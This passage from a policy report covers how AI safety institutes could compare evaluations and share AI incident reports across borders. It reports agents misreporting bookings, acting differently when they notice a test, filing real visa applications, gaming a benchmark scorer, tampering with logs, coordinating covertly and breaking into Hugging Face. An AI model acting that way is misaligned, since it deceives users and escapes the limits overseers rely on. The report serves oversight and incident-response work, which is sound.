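4. They agree on prompts, tools, temperature and budget, after trying several settings on a few spare tasks. The budget should be large enough that increasing it no longer helps.
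5. They write the scoring rules. These say what counts as success, how to treat unfinished runs, and what to do if an agent never reaches the step that would have tested its safety.
6. They register the plan and run the test separately, without seeing each other's scores.
7. They compare transcripts, starting with tasks that the model solved in one country and failed in the other.
8. They rerun those tasks with one difference removed at a time. The final report gives the original scores as well as the corrected ones.

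The scoring rules need particular care. In a Singaporean task about a delayed delivery, two models did everything the customer could properly ask for in all of Singapore's runs, but none of those runs was fully safe. A single score combining task completion and safety would hide this. A safe rating can also be misleading. In a Korean task, an agent had to summarise reports of software problems without revealing secrets, but it read only their titles. The judge model marked it as safe, while the human annotator said its ability to protect secrets had never been tested.

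People who compare transcripts should check what the agent did, because its own account may be wrong. While booking a flight, an agent in the Singapore–Korea exercise said it could see a message confirming payment. No such message appeared in the record, but the agent added the flights to a calendar and told the user the booking was complete.

The human annotators should also work without seeing the judge model's marks. Annotators in the 2025 language exercise could see the marks, which may have influenced their decisions. The Network kept the marks separate in its next exercise.

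If the institutes run identical code, they can check each other's calculations but will repeat each other's bugs. If each builds its own software, as Singapore and Korea did, differences in their results are harder to explain. They could do both, first running an agreed set-up to see whether they can reproduce a score, then letting each team try to get the best performance it can to see how much the team's skill adds.

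### When is a difference real?

Suppose each institute draws 200 tasks independently from the same large pool, and the model solves 62% of them in Canada and 54% in Korea. The institutes should check whether chance could explain the gap before anyone searches the transcripts for a cause.

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary from one random draw of tasks to another. For the difference between two independent scores, it is

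√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

The gap of 8 points is about 1.6 standard errors. If the two tests were equivalent, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one in ten comparisons. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about −2 to 18 points. The institutes therefore cannot tell from this result whether their tests are equivalent, because the data fit both a true gap of zero and one of 15 points.

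With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. The same gap is now 3.6 standard errors, far too large to be plausibly due to chance, and the interval runs from about 4 to 12 points. The two procedures differ in some way, though the calculation doesn't show how. About 600 tasks each would give the institutes an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points.

If both institutes use the same 200 tasks, this calculation no longer applies. A hard task is hard in both countries, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. The institutes should match the results task by task and count the disagreements. The table shows two ways they could get 62% and 54% on the same 200 tasks.

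| Result | Similar pattern | Very different pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both countries | 104 | 76 |
| Solved only in Canada | 20 | 48 |
| Solved only in Korea | 4 | 32 |
| Solved in neither | 72 | 44 |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.4 points | 4.4 points |

If *b* tasks are solved only in Canada and *c* only in Korea, out of *n* tasks, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

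The test then asks whether the disagreements split more unevenly than tosses of a fair coin would. A split of 20 to 4 or worse, in either direction, would happen by chance about once in 650 times, and a split of 48 to 32 or worse roughly once in 11. The scores are the same in both columns, but only the similar pattern gives strong evidence of a difference. A partner can't run this test if an institute publishes only its average.

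The 2024 maths scores show why this is useful. After the debugging, the American and British teams' scores still differed by 1.6 points. The teams reported margins of 0.5 and 0.6, which appear to be standard errors. If the scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.8 and would be barely statistically significant. But both teams asked the same questions, so only the results for each question would show whether the difference is significant.

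Repeated attempts at one task also provide less evidence than attempts at different tasks. Singapore and Korea each did 60 runs on the same six tasks, so a single task that happened to suit Singapore's software could account for up to ten of its successes. The gap between 35 and 21 successes may well reflect a real difference on those six tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about office work in general. In the 2025 hacking tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so an institute with money for more runs would often do better to add tasks.

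### What accepting a foreign result would require

A certification scheme for firewalls relies on a fixed product, an agreed standard, a competent laboratory, checks by other countries, and rules for updates. AI evaluation has some of these, but none in a form that would support general mutual recognition.

An institute can easily identify the exact version of an open-weight model by calculating a digital fingerprint of the file, which changes if the file does. For a model that runs on a company's own computers, the tester has to rely on the company's version label, and public records are often vague even about that. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards* that the same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. The company can also change a product's filters and instructions without changing the model. A foreign institute would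 therefore need a signed statement from the developer that the version on sale is the one the testers evaluated.

The closest thing to an agreed standard is the Network's July 2026 guidance, which explains how to run automated tests but sets no pass mark. Ordinary practice falls far short of it. Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. They also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some may have used different settings deliberately, but readers often can't tell.

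No international body licenses laboratories to test AI models, which matters most when a test finds nothing. If a Canadian team shows that a model can break into a network, Korean experts can read the transcript and check that the model had no improper help. But if the Canadians report that the model failed, the Koreans must also trust that the Canadians tried hard enough. Competent teams got scores more than nine points apart on the 2024 reading test, a far simpler task than breaking into a network. A partner should therefore be quicker to accept evidence that a model is dangerous than evidence that it is not.

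Institutes could check each other's skill at evaluation using a model whose abilities only the checking institute knows. For example, one institute might train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt includes a secret phrase, then ask a partner to find out what the model can do. A partner that misses the ability needs to improve its methods before others rely on its negative results.

The joint exercises are the nearest thing to peer assessment by other countries. Members have shared code, logs and transcripts, and Singapore corrected its maths score in the 2024 pilot as a result. But the exercises have no formal consequences. Institutes have no recognition that they could lose for poor methods, and no one regularly visits them to see how they work.

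Rules for updates may be the hardest part to copy. A firewall maker can usually describe what a software update changes, but an AI developer may retrain a model to be more polite and find that it has also become better or worse at refusing dangerous requests. One solution would be to rerun a fixed set of tasks after every update. If the old and new versions disagreed on about 12% of 200 tasks, as in the similar pattern above, the test would usually detect a change of seven percentage points or more in the score. A larger change would trigger a full evaluation. The institute would have to keep the tasks secret, or developers could train on them.

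### Models that notice a test

AI models may behave better during a test than in ordinary use, even if nobody programmed them to. Firewalls don't normally do this, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The company had programmed them to recognise an emissions test and emit less during it, and regulators accepted the results for years.

In the flight-booking task, an agent that couldn't open the booking site decided that it was in a "demo/test environment" and invented a reservation. Baek and colleagues found such explicit awareness in only one of their twelve tasks. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English across two models. One agent created a fake identity while warning that people should use such "simulations" responsibly. These counts would miss any agent that noticed a test but didn't mention it.

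An agent that suspects it is being tested might behave more carefully because it expects someone to be watching, or do something harmful because it thinks no real person will suffer. Two institutes could therefore get different results just because one built a more convincing fake company.

This is a good reason not to let one institute test for everyone. If a model refuses to leak data in three artificial environments but leaks it in a fourth, more realistic one, the partners have learned something a single test would have missed. They should report how often models mentioned the test, with a few examples, and describe how realistic the environment was. They can't rule out that a model noticed the test without mentioning it.

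### Measuring an ability and judging a risk

Canada and Korea could agree that a model solves 62% of hacking tasks and still disagree about whether it is too dangerous. The score measures what the model did under certain conditions, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. The same model would pose a greater risk to a country whose small companies rarely update their software.

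Local conditions can affect the tasks too. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, some of which mentioned M-Pesa, the mobile payment service many Kenyans use. For the Hindi version, the translators replaced M-Pesa with an Indian service. A model that is good at M-Pesa fraud may be an urgent problem in Kenya but a minor one in Canada.

Mutual recognition should therefore cover only measurements. This limit gives up little, since governments that recognise a firewall certificate can still decide not to buy the firewall. For AI, the testing institute could put its measurements and its judgement of the risk in separate documents and ask partners to accept only the measurements.

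### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for outside organisations to place their own evaluators inside the companies, which could change who produces the evidence. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out terms for this in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and a former chief AI officer of the NSA.

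The letter has five conditions. Evaluators must be independent, control what they write, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should publish their methods and findings after a time-limited redaction process. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should have the same access as the company's senior risk staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

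This could solve some problems that a government institute can't solve from outside. An evaluator with that much access could check that the model on sale is the one others tested, see how it changed during training, and ask staff about failed experiments. The evaluator might also notice an update before a foreign institute knew it had to retest.

The conditions still allow a company to choose its evaluators and, apparently, to pay them if the payment doesn't depend on the result. A company could therefore look for lenient evaluators, as firewall makers can with laboratories. Using several evaluators makes this harder, especially if they publish their disagreements, but a company could still avoid inviting its toughest critics. An evaluator who works beside the same colleagues for a year may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

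Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of such access useful. They would be useful to a foreign government only if the evaluator could pass them on. The letter asks for publication and for direct contact with company boards, but none of its five conditions gives allied institutes a right to see unpublished findings. An institute that wants to use this evidence should ask for that right before the evaluators sign their contracts.

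The letter cites a standard called AEF-1 as one way to turn such conditions into fixed terms. It also links to early examples of the standard's use, including work by the evaluation groups METR and Transluce. If institutes jointly adopted a standard like this, they could agree on which evaluators to trust without inspecting each one separately.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already includes a form of outside evaluation. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early and couldn't find any. Under the code, evaluators should know the risk in question, have experience testing models, and keep information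 secure.

Those requirements resemble the beginnings of a laboratory licence, but the company decides whether an evaluator meets them. Signing the code is voluntary, although a company can use it to help show that it complies with the AI Act. The code does not oblige Canada or Korea to accept an evaluator's findings. The European AI Office would help them more by publishing a list of evaluators it considers competent and inviting other institutes to examine how it chose them.

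### Accepting part of a result

Institutes could accept part of a partner's result and do the rest of the work themselves, instead of repeating every test or accepting everything the partner reports.

| What the partner accepts | What it still does |
|---|---|
| Transcripts and logs, without the score | Marks the answers under its own rules |
| The score, without the judgement of risk | Decides what the score means for its own country |
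| Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability | Reads the transcripts, and keeps testing if the result is negative |
| The whole measurement, after a spot check | Reruns a random sample of tasks |
| One type of test from one trusted institute | Runs all other tests |

Accepting raw data but not conclusions would suit many tests of safety and language. If the French and English annotators disagree about an answer, each country can apply its own rule to the same transcript, which costs far less than running the model again. But rescoring transcripts can't fix a poor test. If the first team used weak prompts, the transcripts will show a weak performance, and the partner may not realise the model could have done better.

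Transcripts of tests on weapons or serious hacking may be too sensitive to send abroad. A partner could instead send two vetted experts to read them at the testing institute and take home only their opinion of the test.

A spot check can find faulty tasks with a fairly small sample. If 5% of the tasks in a large test have a fault, such as a missing file, a random sample of 60 would include at least one faulty task about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The partner would still have to recognise the fault, so someone should read all 60 transcripts closely. This sample would be too small to check the overall score precisely.

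Developers have their own reasons to want institutes to accept each other's results in some form, since separate tests by ten institutes would take up a lot of their time. Scale AI, a company that worked with the US institute on testing methods, planned to let developers test a model once and share the results with the institutes' network if they wished. That would save work, but every institute would then miss whatever that one test missed. For the most serious risks, it would be safer for at least two teams to test separately and for the other institutes to rely on both sets of results.

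Two institutes that already work together could start with one standard hacking test. Each would run the same 1,000 tasks on the same three models, and they would agree in advance to accept a difference of up to five points between their scores. If their results differed on about 12% of tasks, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be roughly two points, so the observed gap would have to be less than three points to stay within the limit. After three such results, each could accept the other's scores on that test for a year, provided that both kept the transcripts and repeated the comparison whenever either changed its software.

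## How to report AI incidents and share them across borders

AI safety institutes can plan a joint test months ahead, but they also need to hear from each other when an AI system suddenly does something harmful or unauthorised. Cyber agencies routinely share news of cyber incidents. If a new kind of ransomware shuts down a hospital in Rotterdam, the Dutch response team can describe it that afternoon to its counterparts abroad, who can then check their own hospitals for it. The AI safety institutes don't seem to have such a procedure. They would first have to agree on which events to report, and existing rules differ widely on that.

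### What counts as an incident

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had applied for American visas. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

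This fits the definition of a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a week after the disclosure. In a control incident, an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep people in charge. The actions count even if they affect nobody outside the developer, but they don't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed them, for example through commands hidden in a web page.

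An AI system is the source of a control incident, which is also a cyber incident if the target is a computer system. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both. But a control incident could also be an unauthorised payment, or a robot arm that moves when it shouldn't.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a firewall had blocked the visa model from reaching the real website, that would probably have been a near-miss.

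American state laws set a much higher bar. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
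- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses largely the same definition.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The OECD, which has tried to standardise these terms, defines an AI incident in a similar but broader way. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard".

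The table applies these definitions to three events, of which only the first is real.

| Event | US practices | California and New York | EU | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test files real visa applications | Control incident | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Perhaps a hazard |
| A firewall stops an agent from leaving its test environment | Near-miss | Not reportable, unless the agent also deceived its developer | Not reportable | Hazard |
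| A criminal tricks a model into helping to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies | Cyber incident, not a control incident | Probably not reportable | Serious incident | Incident |

The patient's death is the most serious of the three incidents, but it would fall outside both the American definition of a control incident and the two state laws because the model was following a criminal's instructions. An institute that promised to share "all AI incidents" could mean something different from what its partner expected. Partners could avoid this misunderstanding by agreeing which of a dozen example events count as incidents before they debate a definition.

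Proposals for new reporting systems also have gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) leaves out cases in which outsiders compromise the AI system. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI to nuclear power and aviation and would legally require companies to report national security threats, but only after they have deployed a system. That requirement would not have covered the visa applications, because the model was still being tested.

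*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommends that governments write emergency protocols for the most severe incidents, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system and the consequences may be catastrophic. If a reporting system covered only incidents that severe, the people writing those protocols would have almost nothing to learn from.

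### Who must report, and how fast

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Can the recipient pass the report abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practices (voluntary) | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Affected parties, US agencies and the public | None in law | Depends on the terms on which the developer shares it |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models; members of the public may also report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | The law names state and federal recipients but no foreign ones |
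| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Apparently no provision for it |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement |
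| OECD framework (voluntary) | Anyone who adopts it | No central recipient for confidential reports | None | It offers a common format, not a channel |

For a foreign institute, the last column matters more than the deadlines. If a California company reports a serious incident to the state on day 15, a tester in Seoul may hear nothing until the state publishes its yearly summary, which will be anonymized and aggregated. The EU has the clearest route for sharing reports abroad, but the Act refers to foreign "regulatory authorities", and few AI safety institutes are regulators. Lawyers would have to decide whether Canada's institute qualifies, preferably before an emergency.

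Reporting deadlines can also do less than they appear to, because they usually start when the company discovers the incident. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police complained of a delay of about two months. Because most of that time passed before the company knew, better monitoring could have shortened the delay by weeks, compared with days at most for a 72-hour reporting rule.

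Monitoring is a weak point across the industry. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests. Painter's explanation is that there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

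AI safety institutes could wait years for a shared incident reporting form if they don't agree on one until a law requires it. In 2022, Congress passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The detailed rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). In the meantime, CISA has expanded its reporting form to collect more detail on attackers' methods.

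### The October 2026 practices

The visa applications prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up in late September, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At a meeting on 15 October, it adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, at that meeting to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

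The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten practices. The document looks like a joint cyber advisory, with a TLP:CLEAR label, a version number and references to existing cyber standards. NIST's CAISI wrote it with two agencies that have co-signed many such advisories. But all three authors are American, and they don't explain why no ally signed. The most likely reason is haste, since Anthropic had disclosed the visa applications only about a week earlier. The phrase "super intelligence" may also have put some partners off.

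The practices follow the life of an incident through five stages.

To prepare for incidents, developers should give agents only the access they need, tell them clearly where the task ends, and limit their contact with the internet and with each other. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and build a way to stop the agents quickly. They should also hold drills and give outsiders a way to report problems.

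**Detect.** Developers should monitor agents for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitoring systems themselves.

**Respond and recover.** Developers should keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, work out what the agents did and why, stop the activity, and strengthen their controls before restarting. Johnson notes that the agencies want senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they have been told the risks.

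**Report.** The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The order of the reporting steps makes sense. In the Philadelphia case, the police needed the news before any federal agency did, because they could have dropped a false lead as soon as they knew its source. However, a developer can notify only the people it can identify, and an agent may have touched systems the developer doesn't know about. The channel for outsiders' reports partly addresses this problem. For example, a shop in Lyon that finds strange orders from an AI agent needs an email address at the developer that somebody checks.

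According to Hoefer, the document sets up channels for reporting both incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. A French institute would learn of the shop's problem only if one of those agencies passed it on, or if the developer went beyond the practices and told the institute directly. Public reports would reach everyone, but usually after the developer has finished investigating.

The practices also lack a shared severity scale. Under them, each organisation should write its own, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. One company could therefore rate the visa applications as trivial and another as grave, and a recipient abroad could not compare the two reports. CVSS scores have many faults, but a 9 means roughly the same thing in different countries.

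The document and the press release that the NSA (2026) issued four days later describe the central term, "control incident", differently. The press release describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. The document requires no outside effect, and it refers to the operator's limits rather than the user's intent. A company that read only the press release might not report an agent that disabled its own monitoring and did nothing else.

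Japan AISI has its own approach, called AI-IRS, which assumes that incidents are inevitable and focuses on people's ability to observe what a system is doing and contain it. Without that ability, the institute warns, an organisation may not know how far an incident has spread and may shut down far more than it needs to. The Japanese and American approaches are compatible enough, and both build on NIST's older guidance for cyber incidents, so a joint version looks feasible.

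NIST has also published IR 8621, a report on a workshop it held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Participants discussed both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the work they thought was still needed: updated guidance on responding to cyber incidents, help for model developers preparing for them, better monitoring and evidence collection, more information sharing, and a clearer split of responsibilities between developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users.

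The last item would cause the most trouble across borders. Suppose a Korean bank builds an agent on an American model, and the agent moves customers' money without permission. The bank has the logs, while the developer knows the model and can see whether other customers have the same problem. If each assumes the other will report the incident, neither country's institute will learn about it.

At the workshop, NIST proposed one line of work on cyber attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. Its example of the second was a model that encourages a user's delusions. Separating the two seems sensible, because the cyber agencies can adapt their usual methods for the attacks but have little experience with cases like NIST's example.

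### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents with a benchmark called ExploitGym. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, though nobody had told them to attack it.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigate. Three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their report. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another,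 coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. METR counted about 700 that joined the attack.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7–13 July | The period that OpenAI defined as the incident |
| Late July | OpenAI had publicly reported the break-in and said that it had deactivated the main model involved and restricted researchers' access to it |
| 27 August | Greenblatt summarised the investigators' newly published report |
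| 16 October | The three US agencies published their practices |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI over the attack |

The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, although related activity had begun earlier. The investigators could not question the main model, and they relied on OpenAI's other models to read much of the record. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

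The explanation of the agents' motive changed between July and August. After OpenAI's announcement, The Decoder reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The difference matters to other evaluators because hiding the answers better would help against agents that want the solutions, but perhaps not against agents that already know how to cheat and worry that the scorer will catch them.

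### Would anyone have had to report it?

Suppose OpenAI recognised the break-in on Monday 13 July, the last day of the period under investigation. If SB 53 applied, California's reporting deadline would have been 28 July. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 16 July had its law been in force. The EU's code gives companies five days to report a serious cyber security breach involving a model, so its deadline would have been 18 July.

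It is far from clear that any of these rules applied. Nobody appears to have died or been hurt, so in California the question is whether the agents deceived their developer to get round its controls. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and METR found that they seldom seemed to be hiding from people. A state official could reply that the scorer and the logs were part of how the company monitored its models. The two would then have to argue whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Settling that could take a company's lawyers most of the 15 days.

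The European rules cover models on the EU market, but an unreleased internal model produced most of the activity. Hugging Face might have had reporting duties as the victim. For instance, if the agents had reached Europeans' personal data, the company would have had 72 hours to tell a data protection authority. But a privacy regulator would be unlikely to alert Singapore's AI safety institute.

The case is easy to classify under the October practices because the agents' actions were significant and uninstructed, crossed limits the operator had set, and affected an outside company. However, the practices are voluntary and came three months too late.

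So one of the best-known AI incidents of the year may not have been reportable to any government as an AI incident. Legislators could fix this by adding a reporting category for agents that break into systems outside the developer's control, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### How to warn the other institutes within a day

An institute can act without new laws. The steps below assume that CAISI, as the American institute was then called, had agreed on three things with OpenAI and its foreign partners beforehand: a telephone number that somebody answers at night, a standard form, and the company's consent to a short warning after any serious incident. The steps start at 09:00 in San Francisco on 13 July.

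1. **09:00.** OpenAI stops the agents and calls Hugging Face, then CAISI. The duty officer asks whether the attack is still going on, who else may be affected and what other people could do about it.
2. **11:00.** CAISI calls CISA, and they agree which of them will talk to companies and which to foreign partners.
3. **13:00.** CAISI drafts a warning that contains only what a recipient needs in order to act. It leaves out how the agents got out, which weaknesses they used and what the transcripts contain.
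4. **14:00.** OpenAI gets one hour to correct mistakes and point out secrets. It can ask for changes but can't stop the warning.
5. **15:00.** CAISI sends the warning to the other nine members of the Network and telephones each of them. It is 23:00 in London, 01:00 in Nairobi and 07:00 the next day in Seoul.
6. **Overnight.** The members check their own tests, tell their national cyber agencies and reply with anything similar they have seen.
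7. **09:00 the next day.** CAISI sends a second notice with corrections and the members' replies.

The first warning could be very short.

> TLP:AMBER+STRICT. You may also tell your national cyber agency. First notice, 13 July 2026, 22:00 UTC.
>
> AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym at OpenAI entered Hugging Face's systems without being told to. OpenAI reports that it has stopped them, but CAISI has not confirmed this. If you are running ExploitGym, pause it until you have checked that agents cannot reach the internet or each other. If you use files from Hugging Face, ask the company which ones are safe. CAISI does not know the cause of the incident. It will send the next notice on 14 July at 16:00 UTC.

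The sentence about national cyber agencies is necessary because TLP:AMBER+STRICT would otherwise keep the warning inside the institute that received it. The notice also lists the cause as unknown. A first notice that gave theft of the answers as the motive could have led nine institutes to work on the wrong problem.

Institutes should agree to the same steps for their own tests, because they run powerful agents too. The British institute's incident involving Mythos 5 and the attempted supply-chain attack shows that the first report of an incident could come from a government laboratory. An institute that is slow to report its own accidents will find it hard to insist that companies report theirs quickly.

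Staffing would be the main practical problem. A cyber agency usually has people on duty all night, while a research institute with a few dozen staff may have nobody. Small members could ask their national cyber agency to take incident calls and wake a named expert. That would cost little, but the person on duty would need to know what an AI agent is and whom to wake.

### Which channel could carry the warning?

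NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, separates information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing goes on all the time and in several directions, among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. The warning about Hugging Face would fall between the two, because it is urgent like a report but goes to partners who have no authority over the company. None of the existing or proposed channels was designed for this kind of warning.

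| Channel | Who takes part | What it covers | Problem for an urgent warning to allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading AI companies | Flaws, threats to models and worrying capabilities | No foreign institutes |
| AI sharing centre, proposed in 2025 | Companies and US agencies | Threats to AI security | Designed for the United States |
| The Network | Ten governments or government-level bodies | Mostly evaluation methods so far | No published procedure for incidents |
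| US–China channel | Two governments | AI incidents | Excludes all other countries |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell each other about exploitable flaws, attempts to gain access to their models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades companies on safety, found it unclear how members use the agreement in practice. The forum could probably have spread the news fastest, since engineers at rival companies run similar tests and would have understood it at once. But the three categories were not written for a case like the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were not a flaw in a product, and no outsider was manipulating them. Members would have to treat the break-in as evidence of a dangerous capability, although the surprising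 part was that the agents used that capability without instructions.

A company in the forum may also hesitate to tell its competitors that it lost control of a thousand agents, and the members may collectively prefer that governments find out later. An institute that wants to use the forum should ask for the right to receive the same notices as members on the same day.

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a sharing centre for AI security, modelled on those that banks, hospitals and power companies already have. Companies send reports to a centre's small staff, who remove the sender's name and pass on a warning. This suits embarrassing incidents better than messaging rivals directly, but it works less well when only a handful of companies could have been the source, because others can guess which one it was.

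A foreign partner may struggle to work out whom to call in Washington. According to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, the task force is designing one reporting process, the three agencies have set up another, and CISA, the office that allied cyber agencies know best, is not part of the task force. One named contact for foreign institutes, with authority to pass messages to everyone else, would solve most of this.

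The Network has the most suitable membership of the four. Its members could begin with a mailing list, a list of phone numbers and a drill twice a year, and leave the definitions until later. They could also draw on earlier work. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, reports that participants in its Athens Roundtable held closed discussions about which institutions and infrastructure governments need for serious AI incidents, and built on the OECD's work.

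The US–China channel has a different purpose. Axios reports that the United States announced it, along with a bilateral dialogue on AI, after a summit in September 2026. China is not in the Network, so no other channel described here reaches its government. If agents under test in California broke into a ministry in Beijing, Chinese officials might well assume that American intelligence was responsible. A quick call to explain could prevent retaliation for something that no government had ordered. Such a call requires much less trust than exchanging test methods, and both sides have an obvious interest in it.

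A hotline is useful only if someone answers it. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could test the AI channel with a harmless message every month and agree that answering does not count as an admission.

### Objections to sharing incidents

Companies worry most about lawsuits. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. The legal risk is growing because courts may come to see attacks by AI agents as foreseeable, as Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts. California's lawsuit makes that argument about Hugging Face, according to the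 Los Angeles Times.

At a meeting on 12 November, White House task force officials asked federal agencies to limit penalties for at least twelve months so that companies would report serious incidents. This reversed the threats of a month earlier, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites an unnamed official. A federal promise may not help much, because it would not bind California or a foreign regulator. It could also go too far if companies stopped fearing penalties for careless testing as well as for honest reports.

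American aviation has a better compromise, in which pilots can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them, except for crimes and accidents, but it can still act on evidence from elsewhere. Most AI safety institutes could run a similar system for AI incidents because, unlike the European AI Office, they cannot fine anyone. Even in cyber security, Congress has let lapse the legal protection that American companies had for sharing threat information.

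A short warning about an incident can leave out secret information, as it can for test results. The specimen notice above contains no trade secret, no transcript and nothing that would help another agent or a human hacker. OpenAI later let outsiders publish a long account while it withheld some information. Secrecy is a real obstacle if the incident happens in a classified test, because someone would first have to prepare an unclassified version for the Network.

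There now seem to be enough AI incidents to learn from, which was more doubtful a year or two ago. Johnson reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites over the summer of 2026, and that many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. METR had already documented dozens of incidents at the major companies, according to The Decoder. METR asks companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders.

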